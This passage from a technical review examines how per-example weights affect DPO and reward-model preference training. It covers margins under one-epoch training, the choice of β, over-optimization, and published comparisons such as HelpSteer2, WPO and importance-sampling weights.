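| *Towards Spec Learning* (low-rank) | 1,000 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 |

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) and *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) follow the same pattern, training for one epoch with learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ and $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

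### What a single pass changes

The argument about infinite margins assumes that the model trains on the same labels repeatedly until it fits them. In a one-epoch run, the model trains on each pair once, and the gradient for that pair is computed before the model has learned anything from it. The label acts as a fresh draw from the population, so the expected gradient is the same as it would be with unlimited labels. In theory, a one-epoch run is therefore closer to training on unlimited data and stopping early than to training on separable data.

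In one pass, the model sees each pair only once, so a pair's weight matters mostly through what the model learns from it about similar pairs, such as other coding prompts. Datasets with several pairs per prompt are a partial exception. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) made three pairs from each prompt, all with the same chosen response, so one pass trained on that response three times.

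A toy calculation shows when the difference between fresh and repeated labels starts to matter. Suppose there are two kinds of pair, with weights of 8 and 1, and each kind depends on its own parameter. In one case, training reuses the same labels, which never conflict. In the other, every label is fresh and 90% of people agree. The table gives the margin of the weight-8 pairs when the weight-1 pairs have reached the margin in the first column.

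| Margin, weight 1 | Margin, weight 8, repeated labels | Margin, weight 8, fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 2.09 | 1.75 |
| 1.5 | 3.62 | 2.19 |
| Limit | infinite, with a lasting gap of 2.08 | 2.20, with no gap |

Early in training, the weights have a large effect whether labels are fresh or repeated, and the two cases are nearly the same. With fresh labels, the effect eventually disappears because both margins reach the log-odds of a 90% preference. With repeated labels, the gap between the margins remains but becomes small relative to the margins themselves.

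Margin size is therefore a better guide than training accuracy to how much effect the weights still have. Reward accuracy could reach 100% with no margin above 0.1. In the first epoch, the accuracy that training software logs also doesn't measure how well the model fits the training data, because the model has not yet trained on the pairs it is scoring.

Developers seldom publish final accuracies and margins with their training recipes, so the evidence on how far real runs get is indirect. Chen and colleagues trained their smaller models for five epochs, but few of the wrongly ranked pairs had flipped by the time validation loss was lowest. This suggests that training changed the models modestly, although whether a pair flips also depends on how strongly the reference model favoured the rejected response.

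The small values of $\beta$ in current recipes also keep margins small. Adam largely cancels the overall scale of the gradient, so cutting $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 has little effect on how far the log-probabilities move in the first steps, but the log-probabilities have to move ten times as far to reach a given margin. At all five model sizes, Mahadik and colleagues got their best overall benchmark scores with $\beta = 0.01$, the lowest value they tried. At that value, a pair whose log-probability ratio has moved by 50 nats still has a margin of only 0.5. The model's behaviour could therefore have changed a great deal while the weights still had most of their early effect.

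### Training past the best point

Developers have good reasons to stop preference tuning before the per-example weights stop mattering. According to *Olmo 3*, more preference tuning improves performance up to a point that depends on the task, then makes it worse. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of over-optimization as a well-known problem in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. To address it, they train several models on separate parts of the data and favour responses on which the models agree.

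*GroupDPO* (2026) reports an extreme case from training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with a variant of DPO that compares groups of eight responses. With $\beta = 2$, the model's average score on six mathematics tests fell from 38.2 at an early checkpoint to zero at the end of the run. When the loss also included a term that rewards making good responses likely, the average fell only from 50.6 to 46.5. With that term and $\beta = 10$, it fell from 51.2 to 50.4.

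A larger $\beta$ also helped in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. In one experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model tuned with $\beta = 0.05$ collapsed into counting or endless repetition, so the developers raised $\beta$ to 0.2. Although $\beta$ can't restrain DPO at the end point of unlimited training, a larger $\beta$ makes a pair's push fade sooner in a finite run. The push falls to about a quarter of its initial strength after 10 nats with $\beta = 0.2$, compared with 40 nats with $\beta = 0.05$. The experiment's learning rate of 20 × 10⁻⁶, higher than any in the table of recipes, may also have contributed to the collapse.

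Validation loss is a poor guide to the best settings. Mahadik and colleagues found that it barely correlated with benchmark scores across all their runs. For the smallest model, the settings with the lowest validation loss gave the worst chat performance. This is partly because losses under different values of $\beta$ aren't comparable, but the correlation was also inconsistent at a fixed $\beta$.

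For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations of settings differed by 295 Elo points, which means the best model would win about 85% of direct comparisons with the worst. That difference is larger than the 176 points that DPO gained in total over the starting model. If weights change the effective learning rate as well as the relative emphasis on different pairs, the effect of the learning rate could easily hide the effect of the emphasis or be mistaken for it.

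### Rankings and sampled responses

A language model samples from its probabilities, so a gap between two margins can affect what it writes even where the rankings are the same. For a given gap, the change in probability is larger when $\beta$ is smaller. The lasting gap of $\log 8$ is 20.8 nats of log-probability ratio at $\beta = 0.1$ and 208 nats at $\beta = 0.01$. Under the length-normalized loss with $\beta = 5$ and 200-token responses, it is 83 nats.

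Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 nats in two pairs, with weights 8 and 1, and training stops when their margins are 2.09 and 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response in the heavily weighted pair has gained 20.9 nats on the rejected one, so when the model writes one of the two, it writes the chosen one 71% of the time. In the other pair, the chosen response has gained 5 nats, and the rejected one is still about three million times more likely. Reward accuracy counts both pairs as correct because both margins are positive.

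If training continues until the margins are 7.1 and 5, the chosen response leads by 51 nats in one pair and 30 in the other. The model then almost never writes either rejected response, so the remaining gap no longer matters for these two pairs.

Whether weights change a benchmark result also depends on how the model generates text. Mahadik and colleagues ran Arena-Hard, one of their chat benchmarks, at a temperature of zero, so the model always picked the most likely next token. At that setting, small changes in probability affect the output only if they change which token is most likely. Their Elo evaluation used a temperature of 0.6, so the model sampled from its probabilities. The same weights could therefore affect one benchmark and not the other.

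### When chosen responses become less likely

The margin doesn't determine the total probability of the two responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO's loss determines only the ratios between the probabilities of responses in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has one pair and the ideal odds are 3 to 1. A model that gives the two responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.03 and 0.01, whatever positive weight the pair has. The second model puts 96% of its probability on responses that nobody compared.

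Which responses gain probability depends on the network's internal representations. Razin and colleagues analysed a simplified model and found that, when each response is a single token, training moves the model along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' output vectors. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remainder may point towards a different token. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01.

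For longer responses, their theory leads to a similarity score,

$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. They tested this by training models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the scores in a set, the more the chosen responses' probabilities fell, while in the sets with the lowest scores they rose. Counting how many edits separate the two texts did not predict the fall. The results were similar for IPO, so a finite target doesn't prevent the problem.

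If a model trains on one pair alone with very small steps, a larger weight only makes the response probabilities change faster. In a mixed dataset, some pairs raise the chosen response's probability and others lower it, and the weights affect which effect is stronger. Two sets of weights could therefore produce similar rankings but shift probability toward very different responses.

Mild downweighting may not fix the problem, though. In the safety experiment where training made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse less often, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Filtering prevented this drop in refusals only when Razin and colleagues kept no more than about 15% of the pairs. If they had given the other 85% a weight of 0.1 instead of removing them, those pairs would still have carried 36% of the total weight.

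Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, blame the loss function instead. If the chosen response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, DPO's loss is ten times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability. They propose rebalancing the two sides of each pair, which a per-example weight can't do because it multiplies both sides equally. However, DPO's loss is equally sensitive to changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, so the imbalance exists only when changes are measured in probability. Their analysis also assumes that changing one response's score has almost no effect on any other's, whereas Razin and colleagues trace the falling probabilities to such effects.

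### How often each response appears

Kim and colleagues also studied how the choice of training responses affects the speed of learning. In their analysis, a step of gradient descent makes a response more likely if its true win rate against its opponents is higher than the win rate the model predicts. The change is proportional to the gap between the two win rates and to how often the response appears. Increasing the weight of all of a response's comparisons equally is like making the response appear more often, so it speeds up the change without reversing it. Increasing the weight of only some comparisons changes the mix of opponents, and therefore both win rates.

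The theorem implies that in a dataset with one label per pair, every chosen response should become more likely at the first step. This held when Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, but many chosen responses became less likely when they trained on many pairs at once. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses, which are not part of the theorem. Overlap between different training pairs can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues saw the same drop when they trained on a single prompt.

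Kim and colleagues used a simplified model with a numerical answer to compare ordinary sampling with drawing several responses and keeping the best as one side of the pair. When the model's average answer is three standard deviations from the target, the best-of-several method makes the loss about five times as curved as ordinary sampling does, which generally speeds up learning. Close to the target, it makes the loss at least 25% less curved. Emphasizing good responses may therefore help most early in training.

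They also tested this on a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters. Replacing the chosen responses with the best of several samples from the model gave a win rate of 52.7% against DPO on the original data. A second round, which started from the improved model, raised the win rate to 58.6%. These gains don't show that weights would have the same effect, because the method added new responses and the second round also added more training. A weight can only change the emphasis among responses already in the dataset.

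## What have direct comparisons of weighted and unweighted preference losses found?

Most published comparisons favour the weighted loss. The gains are around one point for reward models and range from zero to nearly nine points for DPO. However, few of these experiments separate the effect of the weights from other differences between the runs, and one method that did well in its developers' experiments did badly in another group's.

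### Strength of preference in a reward model

The cleanest comparison is in HelpSteer2-Preference, where Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same 6,766 pairs with three losses. The first was the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the second multiplied that loss by the strength of preference, and the third put the strength inside the logistic function as a margin term.

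They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in four categories. Chat compares good responses with bad ones, and Chat-Hard compares great responses with good ones. Safety compares refusals with compliance, and Reasoning compares correct with incorrect math and code. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

They also repeated the comparison starting from a better model, one already trained to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings. It scored 93.0 before any preference training.

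| Start | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Language model | Margin term | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Language model | Weighted | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Helpfulness model | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
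| Helpfulness model | Margin term | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Helpfulness model | Weighted | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Weighting beat the plain loss by 1.2 points from the first start and 1.0 from the second. The gain on Chat-Hard was similar both times (3.2 and 2.8 points), but weighting helped Reasoning from one start and hurt it from the other. Chat-Hard contains 456 comparisons, so the gain there means 13 to 15 more correct answers.

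The annotation guidelines may explain why the gain was in Chat-Hard. Annotators were supposed to choose "much better" when one answer was right and the other wrong, and "slightly better" only when the responses did not differ in correctness or in following instructions. Giving "much better" pairs a weight of 3 and "slightly better" pairs a weight of 1 therefore makes correctness and following instructions count for more than clarity and formatting. This could help on Chat-Hard because much of it comes from LLMBar, a benchmark that tests whether a judge can recognize which response follows the instructions. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

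Wang and colleagues suggest instead that weighting by strength helps because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, so the weights favour reliable labels. Their filtering results are consistent with this. When they put back the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most, the best weighted model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Giving those tasks a weight of zero had therefore helped about as much as weighting the rest by strength.

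The shift in the ideal log-odds is a less likely cause. Strength weights mostly exaggerate existing preferences without changing which response gets the higher reward, which is all RewardBench measures. The shift could matter where a minority feels strongly enough to outweigh the majority, but Wang and colleagues had removed the most divisive tasks and trained on a single averaged label for each of the others.

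#### How solid is the gain?

Training lasted one epoch, which is only about 53 updates in batches of 128, and the first ten were warm-up. Wang and colleagues stopped there because a second epoch raised the validation loss sharply and lowered the RewardBench score. The result therefore applies to a model that has seen each pair once, which is when weights should in theory have most of their effect.

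The weights also raise the average size of the gradient. The published spread of the ratings implies that about 43% of pairs had a weight of 1, 36% a weight of 2 and 21% a weight of 3, for an average of 1.8. Under plain gradient descent, the weighted run at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ would have taken steps about as large as an unweighted run at 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. The runs used AdamW, which cancels a constant factor, so this probably explains little of the gain. A bigger worry is that the plain loss did best at 3 × 10⁻⁶, the highest rate in the search, and might have done better at 4 or 5 × 10⁻⁶. From the second start, all three losses did best at the lowest rate tried.

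The scores are also noisy. Wang and colleagues report one score per loss, without repeating runs over random seeds, and the sampling error on each overall score is about 0.6 points. For every learning rate, they evaluated up to four checkpoints on RewardBench itself and kept the best, so each score in the table is the highest of about twelve. This treats the losses equally but inflates all the scores. They also retrained their best weighted model without 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench, and its score fell by 0.4 points. If removing so few prompts can move the score that far, a gap of 1.0 to 1.2 points is only suggestive, and the best reason to believe it is that the results from the two starts agree.

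#### Why the margin term did worse

Wang and colleagues fault the margin term for giving a high loss to pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which they think could push the model away from correct predictions. The gradients don't support this, because both the margin term and the weight push the predicted gap wider. For a "much better" pair with a predicted gap of 1, the loss is 2.13 with the margin term and 0.94 with the weight, but the gradient factors are nearly equal, at 0.88 and 0.81.

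The two losses differ more at large gaps. When the model has a pair badly wrong, with a gap of −3, the weighted loss produces a gradient almost three times as large as the margin loss does. At a gap of +3, the margin loss produces the larger gradient, by a factor of three and a half, because the gap has only just reached the margin's target. Weighting therefore concentrates training on strong preferences that the model gets wrong, while the margin term continues to widen the gap on pairs it already gets right. With only 53 updates, concentrating on the errors may be more effective.

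### The same weights inside DPO

Wang and colleagues also tried the three losses in DPO, training the same language model on the same pairs for two epochs, and found almost no difference between the losses.

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 0.01 |
| Margin term | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 0.001 |
| Weighted | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 0.001 |

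All three benchmarks use a GPT-4 model to judge answers. MT-Bench scores them out of 10, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure win rates against an older GPT-4 model. The standard error on AlpacaEval 2 is 1.7 points and the confidence interval on Arena-Hard is almost ±3 points, so neither shows any effect. Wang and colleagues call the weighted version the best, but its clearest lead is on MT-Bench. That benchmark has only 80 two-part questions, and they also used it to choose checkpoints.

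In principle, the weights should have had a far larger effect here than in the reward model. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, giving wins twice the average weight of losses moves the ideal difference in log-probability ratios by 693 nats. About 211 updates at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ would hardly bring a model near that ideal. The null result is therefore consistent with training that stopped far from the ideal, and it is little evidence of what the weights would do if training continued.

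Wang and colleagues then used their best weighted reward model for reinforcement learning, with much better results than DPO, but they did not run reinforcement learning with the unweighted reward model. It is therefore unknown whether the weighted model's extra point on RewardBench makes a language model's answers any better.

### Later evidence on strength weights

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the weighted loss the default for the larger successor dataset of about 40,000 pairs. They chose it because of the earlier result and did not report a new comparison with the plain loss, so their success with it does not replicate that result.

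They do cast doubt on RewardBench, the benchmark behind the earlier result. By 2025 the top models exceeded 95% on it, and some of its comparisons could be solved by superficial cues. In the mathematics prompts, for instance, the correct and incorrect answers were formatted differently. The researchers switched to RM-Bench, which controls for style more carefully. The best model from HelpSteer2-Preference, which had scored 94.1% on RewardBench after a further extrapolation step, scored 70.7% on RM-Bench.

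The new data also show that strength weights can reflect who did the labelling. One company supplied the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and their ratings cluster around "better". Another supplied the multilingual annotators, whose ratings cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments. If so, weighting the combined data by strength gives an English pair more influence than a multilingual pair of the same quality.

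Meta's experience with the margin term is a useful parallel, although a margin term is not a weight. Meta used the term for Llama 2 but removed it for Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the improvements diminished as the amount of data grew. Meta gave no figures. This pattern would be expected if strength ratings mainly help a model get more out of limited data, so the gain from 6,766 pairs might shrink with 40,000.

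#### A model of graded preferences

A weight is a crude way to use strength ratings. It makes strong preferences count for more, but it doesn't tell the model that a "slightly better" response should have only a slightly higher reward. Afsharrad and colleagues instead treat the ratings as ordered categories. Their model learns a set of cut-offs $\zeta$ along with the rewards, and the probability of a rating depends on where the reward gap $s$ falls among them:

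$$P(\text{rating between cut-offs } \zeta_{\text{low}} \text{ and } \zeta_{\text{high}}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - s)$$

If the cut-offs for "slightly better" are 0.5 and 1.5, the probability of that label is highest at a gap of 1. Training on a pair with that label therefore pushes a gap below 1 up and a gap above 1 down. Under a weighted loss, the same pair always pushes the gap wider.

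They compared the losses on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on both HelpSteer datasets. The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Strength weight | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margin term | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordered categories, symmetric cut-offs | 78.5% | 63.8% |

The strength weight beat the margin term in five of six cases on RewardBench but only two of six on RM-Bench, so the advantage that Wang and colleagues found seems to depend on the benchmark. It also depends on the model. With HelpSteer2 data, weighting scored 5.1 points higher than the margin term for Mistral and 4.5 points lower for Llama. Each result comes from a single seed, and swings this large make differences of one or two points hard to interpret.

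The main tables leave out the plain loss. In a separate analysis, a plain model makes 433 errors on RewardBench and the ordered-category model makes 282. But the ordered-category model's scores in the main table imply many more than 282 errors, so the two sets of results don't seem comparable. The plain model's errors in the separate analysis are also much larger, with the wrong response ahead by 3.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for the ordered-category model. Some of that difference comes from the scale of the rewards. Afsharrad and colleagues penalize large cut-offs, which keeps the ordered-category model's rewards small, whereas nothing stops the plain model's rewards from growing over several epochs.

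They also fitted cut-offs to finished reward models and tried to predict annotators' ratings on new pairs. The weighted model got 10.9% exactly right, less than the 14% expected from guessing among seven ratings, while the ordered-category model got 29.7%. Weighting examples by preference strength evidently doesn't teach a model how strong a preference is.

The other finding suggests that the exact ratings matter little. The researchers moved ratings in the training data one level up or down at random. Even when they did this to every rating, the ordered-category model's RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% on the original data. Its advantage must come mostly from coarse information about preference strength, or from keeping the rewards bounded. Nobody seems to have tried the equivalent test on the weighted loss, which would be to shuffle the weights among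 the pairs and see whether the gain remains.

### Weights from the model's own probabilities

WPO provides the best-replicated gain within a single paper. Zhou and colleagues give each response a weight based on how likely the current model is to write it, and multiply the two weights for a pair. Their default formula for a response is

$$\log w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p_t(y_t) - \log\sum_v p_t(v)^2\Big]$$

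where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $p_t$ gives the current model's probability for each possible token at that position, and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum over $v$ is the probability that a token sampled from the model would have on average. Subtracting its logarithm keeps the weight near 1 for text the model might have written itself, even on prompts where it is unsure what to say.

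Two models were each trained with DPO and WPO on 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other language models. In a second, "hybrid" setup, the pairs mixed each model's own responses with GPT-4's. Both methods used the same learning rate, number of epochs and $\beta$, and each result is an average over five seeds.

*MWPO* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough outside check on WPO by including it as a baseline for its own method. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-v3 instead of GPT-4 as the judge for all models except Mistral.

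| Experiment | Model | DPO | WPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 20.6 | 24.4 | +3.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 28.2 | 33.8 | +5.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues, hybrid | Mistral 7B | 37.9 | 42.0 | +4.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, hybrid | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 44.2 | 45.8 | +1.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 15.1 | 23.5 | +8.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.2 | 12.4 | +1.3 |
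| Xu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6 | 11.4 | −0.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 43.1 | 33.0 | −10.1 |

In Zhou and colleagues' first two rows, the gains are more than five times the standard error across seeds, so random variation in training can't explain them. Results from outside groups are far less consistent. The loss of 10 points is especially odd because the training responses in that experiment came from the instruction-tuned model itself, so their weights should all have started near 1, making WPO behave much like DPO. Unsuitable settings seem a likelier cause than the weighting, but other developers may run into the same problem.

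The DPO baseline also differs between the two Mistral rows on UltraFeedback. Both groups started from Mistral models fine-tuned on the same kind of chat data, but one DPO run scored 20.6 and the other 15.1. That difference is larger than the gain Zhou and colleagues report for weighting.

#### What could cause the WPO gain?

WPO's weights don't depend on the preference labels, so a change in the training target could explain its gain only if the model can't represent the preferences. Otherwise, the gain must come from how training reaches the target or from what the model learns from a limited number of labels. TUR-DPO's weights didn't depend on the labels either, and on their own they barely changed accuracy in mathematics.

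Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by the probability of only one of its responses. Weighting by the rejected response worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the chosen response did worse than plain DPO in most settings.

One reading is that the weights affect the path of training. The rejected-response weight reduces the pressure to lower the probability of text that the model would almost never write. Lowering it further does nothing useful for behaviour and, as Razin and colleagues found, can move probability to unexpected outputs. As a rejected response becomes less likely, its pair also contributes less to the loss, which slows any further decrease.

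There is also a reading in terms of the target, because these one-sided weights do depend on the label. With only the chosen response's weight, the log-odds formula gives

$$u^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{w(x,a)}{w(x,b)}$$

which favours whichever response the model already finds more natural. Weighting by the rejected response flips the sign of the last term and favours the less natural one. The first variant feeds the model's habits back to it, and the second works against them. At the $\beta$ of 0.01 used here, a difference of 0.5 in the last term corresponds to 50 nats. Both readings predict the observed order, so the experiment doesn't decide between them.

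The same weights also improved results with other losses on Mistral. The adjusted win rate rose from 25.0 to 29.4 for IPO but only from 21.5 to 21.9 for SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model. That small difference is hard to interpret because the SimPO baseline used other developers' published models. For IPO, label-independent weights can change the ideal solution, so the weighting may have changed the training target.

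### Weights that work like early stopping

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, used a true importance weight, with a ceiling $\epsilon$ to stop a few pairs from dominating:

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},\ \epsilon\right)$$

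(The paper prints "max", but its text describes an upper limit.) The weight does not depend on the label. It equals 1 for every pair at the start, so training begins exactly like DPO.

DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely, which quickly shrinks the pair's weight. If their log-probabilities fall by a total of 5 nats, the weight drops to 0.7% of its earlier value. DPO's own gradient factor shrinks far more slowly when $\beta$ is small.

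In the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B for two epochs to summarize Reddit posts. The same reward model provided the labels and judged the results. With weak regularization, plain DPO and most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. The weighted version kept improving or levelled off, and it stayed much closer to the reference model. The average ratio fell throughout training, and Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping.

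That makes this the clearest case of a gain from changed training speed. The practical question is whether the weights do better than stopping DPO at its peak. One advantage is that they don't require a validation set to find when to stop. They also act on each pair separately, so the model can keep learning from pairs whose responses remain likely after other pairs have stopped contributing.

A second experiment used one epoch of training on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Weighting raised the win rate from 71.1% to 74.0% with GPT-4 as the judge and from 81.8% to 84.6% with a reward model, averaged over three seeds. On AlpacaEval 2, after training on UltraFeedback, the win rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%, a difference of about four of the 805 prompts.

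### Weights designed to move the target

Xu and colleagues' own method uses two weights that both depend on the label. One grows with the reward margin $m$, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly count for more. The other is larger when the chosen response is the shorter one, to counter DPO's tendency towards long answers. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

$$w = \sigma(m)^{\alpha}\;\sigma\big(\lambda(|y_l| - |y_w|)\big)^{1-\alpha}$$

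Here $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the sensitivity to length. Training treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. Putting it into the log-odds formula and solving for the ideal reward gap gives

$$u^* = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \lambda\big(|b| - |a|\big)$$

So the first weight exaggerates every preference, and the second gives the shorter response a fixed bonus for each token of difference in length. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and responses of equal length, a 70% preference becomes 84%.

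Xu and colleagues' combined method beat DPO on all four models they tried. On Mistral, its adjusted win rate was 23.8, compared with 15.1 for DPO, and its responses were 9% shorter. But that DPO model was another group's published checkpoint, and Zhou and colleagues' DPO run had reached 20.6 from a similar starting point. On the other three models, for which Xu and colleagues searched for good settings themselves, the gains were 1.7, 3.3 and 6.4 points.

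Xu and colleagues' separate tests of the two weights are better evidence that weighting changes the training target. With only the length weight, responses were more than 20% shorter than DPO's at every strength tried. With only the margin weight, they were longer than DPO's, and increasingly so at higher strengths. A higher learning rate would not easily produce changes in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues attribute the longer responses to the training data, in which the chosen responses tend to be longer, so exaggerating the preferences also exaggerates the preference for length.

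The margin weight also affects how much the model learns from pairs it gets wrong. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a margin of −4, the pair's gradient is only 13% as large as it would be under DPO. This reduces the harm from mislabelled pairs, but it also means the model learns less from difficult ones.

#### Reliability weights

Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO goes further, since it can reverse a label. It gives each pair a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the observed label as

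$$w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

The weight sits inside the logarithm, so it is not strictly a multiplier on the loss. At a margin of zero, a reliability of 0.75 halves a pair's gradient, 0.5 removes it, and 0 fully reverses it. The weight depends on the label because it varies with how far the model contradicts that label.

In the fine-tuning experiment, the win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it matched that of the strongest recent competing method. The weights are meant to change the training target, but extra training may also contribute to the result, because the algorithm completes a full DPO fit before it starts the weighted steps. A fair baseline therefore has to train for just as long.

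### What else differed between the runs

The way hyperparameters are chosen can favour either the weighted or the unweighted loss. Wang and colleagues tuned them separately for each loss, which is fair to each but means that their plain and weighted DPO runs used values of $\beta$ that differed by a factor of ten. Zhou and colleagues used the same settings for both methods, which isolates the effect of the weights but may suit one method better. Both approaches are valid, and a careful comparison would report results from each.

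Adam largely cancels the effect of a constant average weight, such as 0.5, where Xu and colleagues' weights start. It cancels less of the effect when the average weight shrinks during training, because it scales updates using past gradients and so adjusts slowly. Shrinking weights can therefore act like a falling learning rate, and they might help less in DPO runs that already have a well-chosen learning rate schedule.

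Some judges also favor long answers, which makes gains harder to interpret. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval's adjustment for length reduced WPO's gain from 5.1 to 3.8 points for Mistral and from 7.0 to 5.6 for Llama, so length accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the raw gain. Judges can also rank the same method very differently. In Nguyen and colleagues' dialogue experiment, a version of DPO that penalizes length came second of five methods according to the reward model and last according to GPT-4. Their own method came first with both, which makes its gain more credible.

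Hardly any of these experiments compared the two losses over long training. Wang and colleagues trained their reward models for one epoch. Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight but kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which may have come from much earlier in training. The main exception is Nguyen and colleagues' two-epoch curves, where the gap between weighted and unweighted training widened over time because the unweighted model got worse.

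## Does the effect of weights survive further training?

Developers often train a model again after preference tuning, and users may fine-tune it for their own tasks. In theory, more training on the same pairs with equal weights should gradually erase the effect of the original weights, while training on other data could preserve it. A model may also keep its preferences on familiar prompts without applying them to unfamiliar ones.

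### More training on the same pairs

Take the two orthogonal examples with weights of 8 and 1 again, and stop at $t = 1$, when their margins are $\log 9$ and $\log 2$. Then continue training with both weights set to 1. Each $e^m$ now grows by one per unit of time, so after $s$ more units the gap between the margins is

$$\log(9+s) - \log(2+s) = \log\frac{9+s}{2+s}$$

The last column shows what the gap would have been if training had kept the weights.

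| Extra time $s$ | Margin, first weight 8 | Margin, first weight 1 | Gap | Gap if the weights stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.69 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 2.94 | 2.48 | 0.46 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 4.69 | 4.62 | 0.07 | 2.07 |

The gap closes because the example with the smaller margin now has the larger gradient. At the switch, its gradient factor is 1/2, compared with 1/9 for the other example. If the weights were still applied, the other example's factor would be 8/9 and the gap would keep growing. So the gap of $\log 8$ is permanent only if training never stops applying the weights.

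This prediction comes from a toy model with two parameters, and its time units don't convert into epochs, but the proportions are still informative. A second run as long as the first removes only a fifth of the gap, and halving the gap takes more than four times the length of the first run. Since DPO models often get worse when training continues too long, few developers would train on the same pairs for long enough to remove most of the effect.

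In DPO, even a small remaining gap can matter. At $\beta = 0.1$, the gap of 1.50 means the chosen response in the first pair has gained 15 nats more than the chosen response in the second. After 10 more units of time, the difference is 4.6 nats, still a factor of about 100 in the odds. After 100 units, it is 0.7 nats, a factor of about 2.

The model's answers on new inputs can change back much sooner. In the earlier example, weighted training gave a new input a positive score at $t = 1$. If training continues with equal weights, the score turns negative after about 2.6 more units of $t$, and the model then gives the same answer as one trained without per-example weights.

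Weights that change the ideal solution should also lose their effect once training continues without them, because further training moves the model to the minimum of the unweighted loss. In the earlier example, where two prompts had to share one reward gap, continuing with equal weights would bring the prediction back from 62.5% to 55%.

The effect of per-example weights may persist in neural networks after the weights are removed. In An and colleagues' two-valley example, large weighted steps moved the parameter into the shallower valley, and removing the weights afterwards would leave it there. Whether anything similar happens in preference tuning is unknown, but because it could, the toy result can't rule out a lasting effect in a real network.

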